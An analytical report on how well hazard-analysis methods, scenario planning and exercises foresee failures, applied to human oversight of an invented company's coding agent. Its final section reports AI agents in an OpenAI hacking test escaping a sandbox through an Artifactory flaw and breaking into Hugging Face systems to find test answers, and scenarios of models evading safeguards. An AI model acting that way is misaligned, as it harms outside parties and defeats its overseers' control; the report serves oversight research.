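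A third incident shows that the hazard extends beyond one aircraft or engine maker. On 11 July 2021, both engines of an Air Baltic Airbus A220 shut down as it landed in Copenhagen. According to Aviation Week's *FAA To Mandate Airbus A220 Engine Software Upgrade*, the automatic throttle commanded thrust to maintain a target, and immediately afterwards a pilot pulled the levers back to idle. Actual thrust briefly differed from commanded thrust. The protection software registered this as a malfunction and shut down both engines once the wheels were on the ground.

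The Copenhagen crew did get a warning during the descent, a light reading "R THROTTLE FAIL", according to the TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation A21F0092* (2021). AeroInside's *Baltic BCS3 at Copenhagen on Jul 11th 2021, both engines shut down* adds that the crew followed the manual's procedure for that warning, but both engines still shut down on landing. An operator can respond to a warning as instructed and still not know what the automation is about to do.

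One of the flaws vanHoudt and Thomas list is very similar. If a pilot moves the levers unusually fast in certain conditions, three systems interact, without any failure, and shut down both engines. They published this description after the Copenhagen landing, so it doesn't count as another confirmed prediction, but it makes it more plausible that the original finding was a real hazard and not a lucky guess.

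The engine case is the best evidence that any of the three methods can predict an accident of this kind. But it covers only one type of software, and someone who helped develop STPA judged how well the prediction matched the incidents. It also doesn't show how many of the other causes on the list could have led to an accident.

The invented company could build a similar flaw into its safeguards. Suppose it adds software that halts every agent if one of them keeps changing live systems after a reviewer rejects a request. Some commands that reviewers approved earlier may still be running when the rejection arrives. The agent would then appear to ignore the reviewer for a few seconds, and the software would halt all the agents in the middle of legitimate changes, even though every part worked as designed. An analyst using STPA would have a good chance of finding this problem, because one of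 the method's prompts is to consider when a halt would itself be unsafe.

### What happened when analysts did not know the answer

The Electric Power Research Institute tested several methods on a system that pumps cooling water into a nuclear reactor. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the test as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. According to slides that Thomas presented to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), no component had failed in the real event, and STPA identified the problem.

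This is a good test of whether STPA does what its developers designed it to do, but a less balanced test of which method is best. FMEA starts from the failure of a part, so an accident in which every part worked is about the hardest case for it. An accident caused by a broken part, such as a cracked pump shaft, might have produced a different ranking. A fair comparison would include several accidents of both kinds, in the proportions in which they occur.

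Thomas and Van Houdt summarise another comparison, from 2020. Separate teams of experienced professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system with automatic controls and human operators. None of them knew about the incidents that had occurred once the system was in operation. Only the STPA team found the critical flaws behind them, including unsafe automation, undocumented assumptions about the operators and faulty procedures. This may be the same study as the nuclear one, since both involve a cooling system and a hidden incident, so it would be unwise to count them as two successes.

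The FAA then sponsored a larger project. About 20 of its specialists took part, along with experts from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies and NASA. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. After a short class and some practice, they applied STPA to systems that regulators had already approved. Another team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the participants saw the records only after finishing their analyses.

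The participants found flaws that professional teams had missed. vanHoudt and Thomas describe three flaws in aircraft that were still flying, each of which could cause software to shut down both engines. One required two failures with a counterintuitive combined effect, another required a single failure that affected several software systems, and the third involved the rapid lever movement.

The project adds less evidence than it first appears to, although it is impressive that newcomers to the method could find such flaws. The flaws were in the same type of engine protection system that Rolls-Royce had analysed in 2014, so the blind test and the confirmed prediction are partly the same success. Thomas, who had known about the case for years, supplied the worked analysis of the shutdown command. Thomas and Van Houdt don't say whether the people guiding the participants were also unaware of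 the incidents. Even an innocent question such as "have you considered what happens in flight?" could steer a beginner towards the answer.

The published results also omit the figures needed to calculate recall and precision: the number of systems, the number of incidents in the records, how many of those incidents the participants anticipated, and how many of their findings were wrong. If the records contained ten incidents, anticipating eight would be a recall of 80%, while anticipating only the two engine shutdowns would be a recall of 20%. Either result would be consistent with the statement that STPA found real flaws.

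### The pilots' expected response in the 737 MAX

The participants also discussed Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to deal with such a fault. It assumed they would recognise unwanted nose-down movement as a familiar problem and counter it within about four seconds. In the simulator tests supporting this assumption, pilots faced only the nose-down movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and misleading alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews first had to work out what was wrong.

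An analyst using STPA would write "the pilot counters MCAS too late" as an unsafe control action and then look for causes of the delay, including problems with feedback. The analyst might notice that one sensor could produce several conflicting warnings at once. But the analyst could still accept the four-second assumption if Boeing's documents presented it as an established fact, because STPA cannot measure how long a response takes.

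The invented company similarly assumes that its engineer can understand a monitoring report in five minutes. That may be realistic for one clear report at midday, but at two in the morning the same fault might also set off alarms from the database, the payment system and customer support, and the engineer would have to read those too.

After the project, vanHoudt and Thomas asked participants whether STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human problems more reliably than current practice. Of the participants, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% gave no answer, which fits 11, one and four people out of 16. This question had the lowest agreement in the survey, whereas everyone agreed that STPA is a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about human behaviour.

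These answers are opinions, and hindsight may have influenced them because everyone knew how the aircraft had crashed. Some participants had also missed part of the discussion of the accidents. Thomas and Van Houdt mention that some regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before receiving the investigators' findings. That would be better evidence, particularly if the groups published dated analyses, but these groups also knew that the aircraft had crashed and that investigators suspected its automation.

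### Longer lists from 21 students

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. The researchers randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and trained them in all three methods. The groups analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Each group used a different method on each system, and the three groups together applied all three methods to every system. The students had up to two hours per task and wrote down the safety requirements they found.

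| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA was significantly more effective than either of the other methods. Students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA but found a 36% larger share of the requirements, so they found slightly more per minute. They did not consider STPA significantly harder to use or understand.

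The shares in the first row add up to 100%. They would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. Either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe when they covered the same three systems, or the researchers added the lists together without removing duplicates. In the second case, the first row measures only the length of each list. The experiment did not test whether the requirements were correct.

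The second row is more informative because a group gets no credit for listing many requirements of the same type. In that row, STPA is well ahead of fault trees but only seven percentage points ahead of FMEA. The researchers took some of the types from a classification by Leveson, who created STPA, which may have favoured it. With only three results per method, one unusually capable or careless group could have caused much of the difference.

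The experiment suggests that beginners with a few hours of training can use STPA and are likely to produce a longer and somewhat more varied list of requirements than with FMEA. It provides little evidence about finding failures of oversight, because the students were looking for software requirements, not requirements for managers, reviewers or procedures.

### Do the methods find different hazards?

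Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system. The system detects obstacles with radar, a camera and other sensors, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The two methods produced similar results.

One reason is that the researchers applied FMEA to more than broken hardware. They also included software defects, errors in timing and communication between components, and software that keeps running but does the wrong thing. An experienced team using FMEA this broadly can find many of the hazards that STPA's supporters say FMEA misses. The team may also have benefited from an STPA analysis of the same system that Sulaman had already published.

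FMEA also ranks problems, which the basic STPA procedure doesn't do. Sulaman and colleagues scored the severity, probability and detectability of each problem from 1 to 5, then multiplied the scores to get a number between 1 and 125. The scores may be little more than guesses, especially for a supervisor's mistakes, but an engineer with 50 possible problems needs some way to decide which to address first.

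Other comparisons favour STPA much more strongly. In 2017, Johnson compared it with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask what would happen if each of a system's functions failed. Separate expert teams examined an unmanned aircraft with software for avoiding other traffic. Thomas and Van Houdt report the results for unsafe coordination, where two controllers give conflicting commands or each leaves a task to the other. Functional hazard analysis missed five of the nine types of unsafe coordination completely, and these accounted for about 45% of the known scenarios. Within the other four types, it missed 55%. Its overall miss rate was therefore about three-quarters:

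0.45 + (0.55 × 0.55) = 0.75

This is weaker evidence against functional hazard analysis than it seems, because the scenarios used for scoring came from STPA. STPA therefore couldn't miss any, while any other hazards that functional hazard analysis might have found would not have counted. The comparison does show that a method based on individual functions tends to overlook problems between controllers, which matters for the invented deployment because its two reviewers have separate queues.

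The aircraft maker Bell found another reason why older methods miss such problems. Its engineers ran STPA alongside the standard methods and planned to add any new findings to the standard documents. They couldn't add some of them because the older forms had no place for complex unsafe behaviour with the kinds of causes that STPA had identified. If a form has space only for which part failed and how often it is likely to fail, an engineer who knows that the pilots will misunderstand a warning may have nowhere to record it.

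STPA has also found problems in familiar equipment. Boeing applied it to a system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during test flights. The company had already used the system for similar tests, but the analysis still produced many new scenarios, including confusing inputs and unexpected interactions with the pilot. Boeing changed software and procedures as a result. Team members believed they would not have found these problems without STPA. They may be right, but no second team checked whether a few days of careful review with another method would also have revealed some of them.

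### How far to trust this record

Thomas was involved in much of the strongest evidence. He wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, presented the nuclear blind test to regulators, and is the source for the claim that the engine shutdowns matched the earlier analysis. He also wrote the FAA report with an official who had sponsored the project. His involvement doesn't make the findings false. The developers of a new method are often the only people who know it well enough to test it, and the engine incidents did happen. Someone else should still judge whether a prediction matched an incident, preferably without knowing which method produced it.

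Success stories are also more likely to be published. Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 uses and evaluations of STPA in aviation, and none of the entries describes a hazard that another method found and STPA missed. This could be because STPA is that good, but the list also draws heavily on presentations at the annual workshop for people who use STPA, and a company that learned nothing from its analysis has little reason to present it there. Several regulators in the FAA project also observed that manufacturers may avoid sharing new safety concerns because doing so could delay approval of their aircraft. Some successes may therefore go unpublished too, but that doesn't make the published ones more representative.

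False alarms get even less attention. Suppose STPA gives the invented company 250 loss scenarios and an engineer needs an hour to check each one, or about six weeks in total. If 25 are real, the engineer spends ten hours for each real hazard found, a small effort compared with the harm of losing customers' data. If only two are real, that rises to 125 hours, and the engineer may well stop reading before reaching the second. L3Harris, a defence company, reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard methods, but the result is hard to generalise without knowing who decided which hazards were relevant.

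STPA's success may depend heavily on who leads the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt write that success is limited without proper training and, in most cases, an experienced facilitator, a role that usually requires years of leading large STPA projects. Few AI companies are likely to employ such a person. Yet among their examples, one team reported learning STPA quickly, and another reported that STPA required less training than other techniques. L3Harris found effective training difficult without expert instructors. These reports could all be accurate, since filling in the four prompts is easier than drawing a good control structure. But if supporters blame every failure on a poor facilitator, no result can count against the method.

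Regulators have found that learning the method takes time. To build their ability to review STPA analyses, NRC staff attended a week-long seminar and a week-long workshop, then tried STPA in 2023 on a case study with documents like those a nuclear company might submit. In an earlier FAA class, most comments on STPA were favourable, but one employee was "not sure how an oversight org would use" it directly. An AI company has a similar problem if an outside consultant does the analysis and leaves a report that nobody on the policy team knows how to update.

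Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim in the handbook that, in comparisons with traditional methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more. If that were generally true, a company could safely drop its older methods, so this claim should be tested more rigorously than most other claims about STPA.

The student experiment is evidence against the claim. The researchers measured coverage as a share of all the requirement types that the three methods found between them. The STPA groups averaged 70%, so they missed almost a third of the types, which must have come from FMEA or fault trees. Supporters can fairly reply that beginners with two hours and a paper form would find less than an expert team, but that narrows the claim to STPA used by experts.

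The older methods are still worth keeping alongside STPA. An STPA analyst can find a broken part by asking why feedback is missing or why a command has no effect, but only if the analysis includes the part in enough detail. An FMEA team goes through the parts one at a time, so for the coding agent it would have to ask what happens if the monitoring service crashes without sending an error message. The on-call engineer would be unable to tell a crashed monitor from an agent that is behaving perfectly. The company can check this in an afternoon by switching the monitor off.

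## What have scenario planning and exercises foreseen?

Planners use scenarios to look for failures that appear only after circumstances change, for example when the agent has three times as much work. Switching the monitor off, by contrast, reveals a fault that already exists.

Government exercises gave clear warnings of problems that later led to deaths in Hurricane Katrina and the COVID-19 pandemic, but they also missed important failures, and officials did not act on many of the warnings. In experiments, scenarios have made people more willing to consider alternatives, but there is much less evidence that they make predictions more accurate.

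### From driving forces to four futures

The standard procedure, as Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe it, has eight stages:

1. Choose the question and how far ahead to look.
2. List the driving forces that could affect the answer.
3. Group related forces and draw how they influence one another, ending in an outcome that could go either way.
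4. Work out two extreme but plausible outcomes for each group.
5. Rank the groups by importance and uncertainty, and keep the top two.
6. Cross the two pairs of extremes to get four combinations.
7. Note the main features of each combination.
8. Write a story explaining how each one comes about.

The fifth stage matters most, because it determines which futures the team will consider. A force that is important but predictable belongs in all four stories. If the coding agent's supplier is almost certain to replace the model within two years, every story should include a new model.

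Planners then test their plan in each future and choose warning signs that would show which one is approaching. A team that has written four good scenarios can easily skip these steps. The UK government's guide to foresight methods, *The Futures Toolkit*, lists scenarios and policy stress-testing as separate tools.

Suppose the invented company asks whether two reviewers and an on-call engineer will still control the agent in two years. It picks two forces, growth in the agent's workload and the reviewers' dependence on the agent. The workload could stay at 400 requests per shift or triple to 1,200. The reviewers could keep in practice by regularly doing some of the agent's work themselves, or by then nobody may have done it by hand for a year.

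| | Reviewers stay in practice | Reviewers depend on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 400 requests per shift | Steady: 2.4 minutes per request, and reviewers can judge a command for themselves | Lost skill: 2.4 minutes per request, but reviewers need the agent to explain its own commands |
| 1,200 requests per shift | Overload: skilled reviewers have 48 seconds per request | Lock-in: 48 seconds per request, and nobody can take over if the agent stops |

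The company can now test its remedies against each future.

| Remedy | Steady | Overload | Lost skill | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire four more reviewers | Unnecessary | Restores 2.4 minutes per request | Adds time, which isn't what is lacking | Adds time but not skill |
| Let the engineer halt the agent without asking | Works | Works | Works, but repairs are slow | A long halt causes an outage |
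| Hold irreversible commands for 90 minutes | Works | Works if somebody examines them | Reviewers may not recognise the danger | Reviewers may not recognise the danger |
| Work without the agent one day a month | Adds little | Hard to schedule | Restores skill | Helps only if it began earlier |

Lock-in is the most useful result. One remedy from the pre-mortem was written permission for the engineer to halt the agent. Two years later, the engineer may still have that permission and a working halt command, but be unable to keep the agent halted for long because nobody can keep the service running without it. A list of faults present at launch would not include this problem, because the reviewers still know how to do the work then.

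The test also shows that the monthly day without the agent has to start before anyone needs it. The company could set a warning sign for this, such as a month in which no reviewer has completed one of the agent's tasks by hand. For overload, it could agree to hire another reviewer once requests pass 600 per shift, when the average time per request falls to 1.6 minutes. Agreeing on the number in advance makes it harder for a manager to explain away the increase later.

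Scenario planning is a poor way to find detailed faults. Commands left in the queue after a halt would be dangerous in all four futures, but nothing in the procedure prompts anyone to check the queue. The grid also treats the two forces as independent, though overworked reviewers will probably rely on the agent more. If so, overload may be only a stage on the way to lock-in, and the company has less time than the grid implies.

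### Making people act out the decisions

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reveals an invented crisis in stages, and participants say what they would do with the information they have so far. So these exercises are better than written scenarios at finding problems that occur when one person hands work to another.

Suppose that in a tabletop exercise, the night engineer halts the agent at 5:40 a.m. after some suspicious deletions and goes off duty at 6:00. The handover note reads "agent halted, looking into it". The facilitator then tells the day engineer that customers are complaining. The day engineer sees no reason for the halt in the note and restarts the agent at 6:20. The night engineer, sitting across the table, had meant it to stay off until somebody checked the backups.

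Both decisions were reasonable. An STPA analyst could have listed "restarts the agent before anyone has checked the backups" as an unsafe control action, but the exercise shows how two particular people would come to do it. Those two people also see this for themselves, and may remember it better than a line in a report.

People discussing a scenario in an afternoon meeting can only say what they think they would do when tired and alone. In a functional exercise, they carry out some of the actions, such as halting a copy of the agent on a test system. This takes more preparation, but it would reveal a halt command that doesn't work. A discussion could miss that fault because participants only have to say that they would halt the agent.

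### More open-minded, but not clearly more accurate

Schoemaker published the best-known experiments on scenarios in 1993. Two concerned confidence ranges. For example, someone might be 90% sure that the agent will send between 350 and 500 requests per shift next year. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, and Schoemaker's MBA students widened theirs after using scenarios.

He suggested that scenarios counteract overconfidence by using another bias, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. "The workload triples and a reviewer resigns" cannot be more likely than "the workload triples", but it may feel more likely because it is easier to picture. A vivid story could therefore make an extreme outcome believable to someone who had been too sure it would not happen.

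The evidence for this explanation has not held up well. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, point out that Schoemaker did not assign students to groups at random, and that some questions had nothing to do with management, such as how many medals a country would win at the next Olympics. They ran a similar experiment and could not reproduce his result. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had already found the opposite effect in psychology students, who became more confident in long-range forecasts after reading scenarios than a control group did.

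Students may also react differently from people who know the subject. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues therefore studied three workshops at US transport agencies in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). Executives and planners judged real investments such as ports and railway lines. Each expert worked through one scenario in a group and then heard the results from the others. At a port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, although the experts changed 69.5% of their individual judgments.

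After the scenario workshops, participants had a stronger preference for flexibility. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%, while support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This preference suits oversight, where a company may want a remedy it can expand later. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with other experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios.

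Two other workshop results should make a company wary of preparing for only one future. After working through a single scenario, experts tended to shift towards investments that did well in it and away from those that did badly. Experts who had been certain beforehand were the hardest to influence. At the port, they changed 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% for the whole group. A policy team that is certain its exemptions are safe might be just as hard to influence.

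Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran a larger experiment with 252 graduate management students. Some completed a full scenario process, some completed part of one, and a control group did neither. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager with this bias might accept an agent whose commands are "97% safe" but reject one whose commands are "3% harmful". They also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions, so this result reflects their opinions more than whether the decisions were better.

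*Overcoming strategic persistence* measured behaviour instead. Players in a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working, and those who analysed several scenarios were better at changing course. How much the analysis helped depended on how well they had been doing before. This evidence of open-mindedness is useful because a company whose oversight has worked for a year is similarly tempted to leave it alone.

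Being open to more possibilities can make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through scenarios gave too much probability to too many outcomes. Suppose a manager estimates a 30% chance that the agent's workload stays level, a 40% chance that it doubles and a 30% chance that it triples. After writing a convincing story about each outcome, the manager raises these to 40%, 50% and 45%. Each figure looks sensible alone, but they add up to 135%, so at least one must be too high. The more open-minded experts in Tetlock's study were more prone to this error, presumably because they could more easily imagine each story coming true.

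Training can counteract the problem. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course of less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group. Scenarios were only one part of the training, which also taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up to one, so the improvement can't be credited to scenarios alone.

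The wording of the instructions also affects how extreme people's estimates are. In a 2025 experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, participants imagined the future of either the coronavirus pandemic or the UK housing market. People asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme estimates. Asking for "plausible" extremes made no significant difference compared with asking for "probable" ones, although planners usually ask for "plausible" extremes because they believe this stretches the imagination further. The coding-agent team might therefore get a more demanding test by asking what workload would surprise it, perhaps 4,000 requests per shift instead of 1,200. More extreme estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, but a team looking for hazards can reasonably consider some futures that don't happen.

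Reviews have not settled whether scenario planning works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most publications describe how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely present robust evidence. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, refer instead to its "proven advantages". Yet one of their co-authors, Phadnis, had earlier written with colleagues that evidence of an effect on managers' thinking was almost nonexistent, and another, Schoemaker, had described the evidence of its usefulness as anecdotal.

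### Can anyone score a scenario?

Scenario planners often object that their stories are not forecasts, so asking whether they came true makes no sense. This is fair about the stories, since four contrasting futures can't all happen, and a team that wrote about lock-in has not made a mistake if the workload stays at 400.

But the stories contain specific claims about hazards that can be checked. For example, "If the workload triples, reviewers will stop reading the commands" can be tested once the workload has tripled. If it never triples, it is fairest to leave the claim unscored. If a hazard that appears in none of the four stories causes an accident, that counts as a miss, whatever the planners intended.

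*Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) shows that this kind of scoring is possible. In December 2015, 40 Turkish students imagined that their government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country, and wrote scenarios for the next six months. The researchers didn't ask for forecasts, but the students' first scenarios contained up to 17 each. Turkey made that decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the forecasts against news reports and other sources. On average, 45% were accurate.

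This is roughly a measure of precision, and a slightly harsh one, because the researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they found no evidence for it. The students had used simple brainstorming rather than the eight-stage procedure. The researchers also did not list the important events that nobody had foreseen, so recall can't be estimated.

Crediting claims instead of stories also keeps a team from getting credit just for describing a wide range of futures. If a team describes a good future, a bad one and two in between, one of them will resemble whatever happens.

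### The founding story

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which is said to have prepared for the 1973 oil shock by imagining it in advance. The usual source is a pair of 1985 articles by Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team. By his account, the team had warned managers before the crisis that oil-producing countries might restrict supply and force up the price.

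If so, it was an impressive warning about the underlying pressure on supply, though the team did not predict the war of October 1973 that set off the embargo. It is much harder to show that the scenarios changed what Shell did, or were the reason it coped better than its rivals. The best-known account is by Wack, who had the most reason to be proud of the work and was writing 12 years later. Later writers have often repeated his account without further evidence. Even Phadnis and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about evidence, cite only Wack for Shell's success.

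Comparing many companies doesn't solve the problem. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning. Derbyshire and colleagues call the Shell story "a laurel on which we cannot rest an entire field forever". Public exercises are a better test because official investigators later compared some of them with real disasters.

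### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, funded by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They had to plan the response to a slow-moving hurricane that sent water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. Katrina struck 13 months later, on 29 August 2005, and flooded about 80% of the city.

The Pam exercise correctly predicted the scale of the flooding, the displacement of more than a million people, and the large number of survivors who would need rescue, shelter and medical care. In its scenario the levees held and water came over the top, but in Katrina several levees and floodwalls gave way. The exercise also predicted more than 60,000 deaths, while the actual toll was fewer than 2,000, partly because it assumed that about a third of residents would leave in time and the great majority did.

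The most damaging gap was transport. Participants in Pam planned mainly for the days after the storm and did little work on how to evacuate people without cars beforehand. They recognised that survivors would need buses, but they had not finished the transport plan when Katrina arrived, partly because FEMA had postponed follow-up work for lack of money. Thousands of people then waited for days at the Superdome, a sports stadium without power or working toilets.

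*Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), the report of the US Senate committee that investigated the disaster, also identifies a failure of ownership. A Louisiana plan adopted in April 2005 made the state's transport department responsible for arranging evacuation transport, but the department's head told investigators that it had done nothing to prepare. The department had not accepted the job it was given. The invented company could make the same mistake if it wrote "the on-call engineer may halt the agent" into a policy that no engineer had read.

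Officials did use some of Pam's results, including plans for places to treat evacuated patients. Engineers and journalists had warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, so the exercise deserves less credit for identifying that risk. Its contribution was to make officials plan who would do what, but they left that planning incomplete.

### Two influenza exercises before COVID-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the UK's response to a severe influenza pandemic. Public Health England concluded in its report that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and listed 22 lessons.

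One of Cygnus's warnings proved accurate. Local officials doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients out to free beds. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many of them without a coronavirus test. Cygnus had identified this hand-off as a weak point more than three years earlier, but it did not foresee that people without symptoms would carry the infection with them, which made the consequences much worse.

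The exercise missed more than that because of its design. Its scenario began several weeks into the pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely, so participants practised coping with illness and death but not preventing infection, and had little reason to discuss mass testing, contact tracing or a national lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) criticised British planning as a whole for assuming widespread infection, and concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

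Exercise Alice, a smaller British exercise held earlier in 2016, was based on a hypothetical outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Its participants did discuss quarantine and contact tracing, so the choice of disease brought the government closer to the measures it would later need.

By June 2020 the government had fully implemented only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic work. However, officials had drafted emergency legislation after the exercise, and the government used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

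The US health department held its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals responded to a simulated influenza outbreak that travellers had brought from China, in which 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The exercise revealed three problems that recurred in 2020: confusion about which federal agency was in charge, uncertainty about where the money would come from, and a shortage of protective equipment that domestic manufacturers could not quickly relieve.

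An influenza exercise was a poor rehearsal for diagnostic testing, though, because laboratories already knew how to detect influenza. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty coronavirus test kits, and for several weeks officials could not tell how far the virus had spread. In oversight terms, this missing signal was one of the worst early failures, whereas the exercise had found problems with authority and resources.

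Officials had very different amounts of time to act on these exercises. American officials had about five months between the end of Crimson Contagion and the first confirmed US case, hardly enough to rebuild a supply chain. British officials had more than three years after Cygnus and still had not finished implementing most of the lessons.

All of them count as predictions that later events confirmed, which is the strongest kind of evidence, but they are famous because a disaster followed. Governments hold many other exercises that nobody remembers, and nobody has counted their false warnings.

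### Why organisations leave the findings alone

Leaders sometimes reject a scenario because it conflicts with their past success. Chermack and colleagues summarise an insider's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs the agency's human spaceflight. In 2005 its director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre was an "integrator" linking NASA with private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020 SpaceX, a private company, carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

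The team had identified a change that its leaders dismissed 14 years before it happened. One of the study's authors had spent more than three decades at NASA and knew the outcome, so the account may make the scenarios look more insightful than they seemed at the time. The study also reports that the rejected ideas had some influence later, when the centre formed partnerships with industry and created the post of chief technologist.

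Other organisations carry out the exercise but ignore its purpose. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that published scenarios about climate change. Most gave few details of their assumptions or of how the results had affected their strategy, and many seemed to treat the work as a formality. An AI company could do the same if a regulator or customer required it to hold an oversight exercise before each release.

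A European Environment Agency review of 52 studies found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they lack support from the people concerned or have no established place in the organisation. The invented company can avoid some of these problems by inviting whoever controls the budget to the tabletop exercise, and by giving each finding an owner and a deadline before it ends. A month later, it could run the early-morning handover again, with different engineers and no warning, to see whether the day shift still restarts the agent.

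## What did scenarios about AI say about human oversight, and were they right?

Scenarios about AI have correctly described several weaknesses in human oversight, some of which appeared about a year earlier than in the scenario. Many of the most specific claims are about 2027 or later, so it is too soon to score them. The scenarios were less useful for predicting how control would fail in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

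Five scenarios and exercises show the range:

- Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, told a year-by-year story about AI. He thought most serious discussion of the future was too abstract and that detailed stories were a neglected addition to it.
- Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each AI it builds to help build the next. The authors drew on forecasts and tabletop exercises, and tried to make predictions that events could prove wrong.
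- The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five possible futures, to help British policymakers write policies that would hold up in any of them.
- CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, is a role-playing workshop. Participants act as elected officials, company executives and their advisers as they compete to develop AI.
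- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise by the US research organisation RAND. Participants act as the president's national security team after a huge cyberattack.

| Scenario | Claim | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | People can check only a small part of what the AI produces | Borne out |
| *AI 2027* | Staff defer to the AI more as its record improves | Borne out |
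| *AI 2027* | Models in internal use escape safeguards that apply to released ones | Borne out |
| *AI 2027* | The company removes staff who might leak safety concerns | Not yet testable |
| *AI 2027* | Leaders keep using a suspect AI because a rival is two months behind | Not yet testable |
| Robot Insurgency | Responders can't quickly tell who is behind an attack by AI agents | Borne out once, on a small scale |
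| Robot Insurgency | The government has no plan for shutting down selected systems | Not yet testable |
| Intelligence Rising | Races between developers are destabilising | Too general to score |
| UK scenarios | Advanced AI may or may not be safe by 2030 | Not yet testable |
| *What 2026 looks like* | AI-generated propaganda increases | Contradicted |

### Too much to check

In the scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3 in March 2027. A day of Agent-3's work takes people several days to check. They can read only a small fraction of its output, so weaker AIs monitor the rest.

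People have already fallen behind with far fewer agents. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers missed a dangerous command while supervising only one coding agent each. The claim that checking takes longer than the work itself is harder to confirm, because the experiment didn't measure how long checking took.

In the story, OpenBrain relies more and more on Agent-3 for strategic decisions in the months after June 2027, and scepticism about its advice declines as Agent-3 does well on short-term decisions. Similarly, the most experienced Claude Code users let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users do. This was an easy prediction, though, because people were already known to watch a reliable machine less closely.

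### The agents that left a test

OpenBrain has also promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. But it counts only external release as deployment, so in May 2027 the British know nothing about the AI it uses internally. If safeguards begin at release, a company's most capable model can do months of work without them.

A real incident exposed this weakness ten months before the date in the story. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable model for internal research only. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. The agents began communicating through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. They used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and broke into systems at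 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

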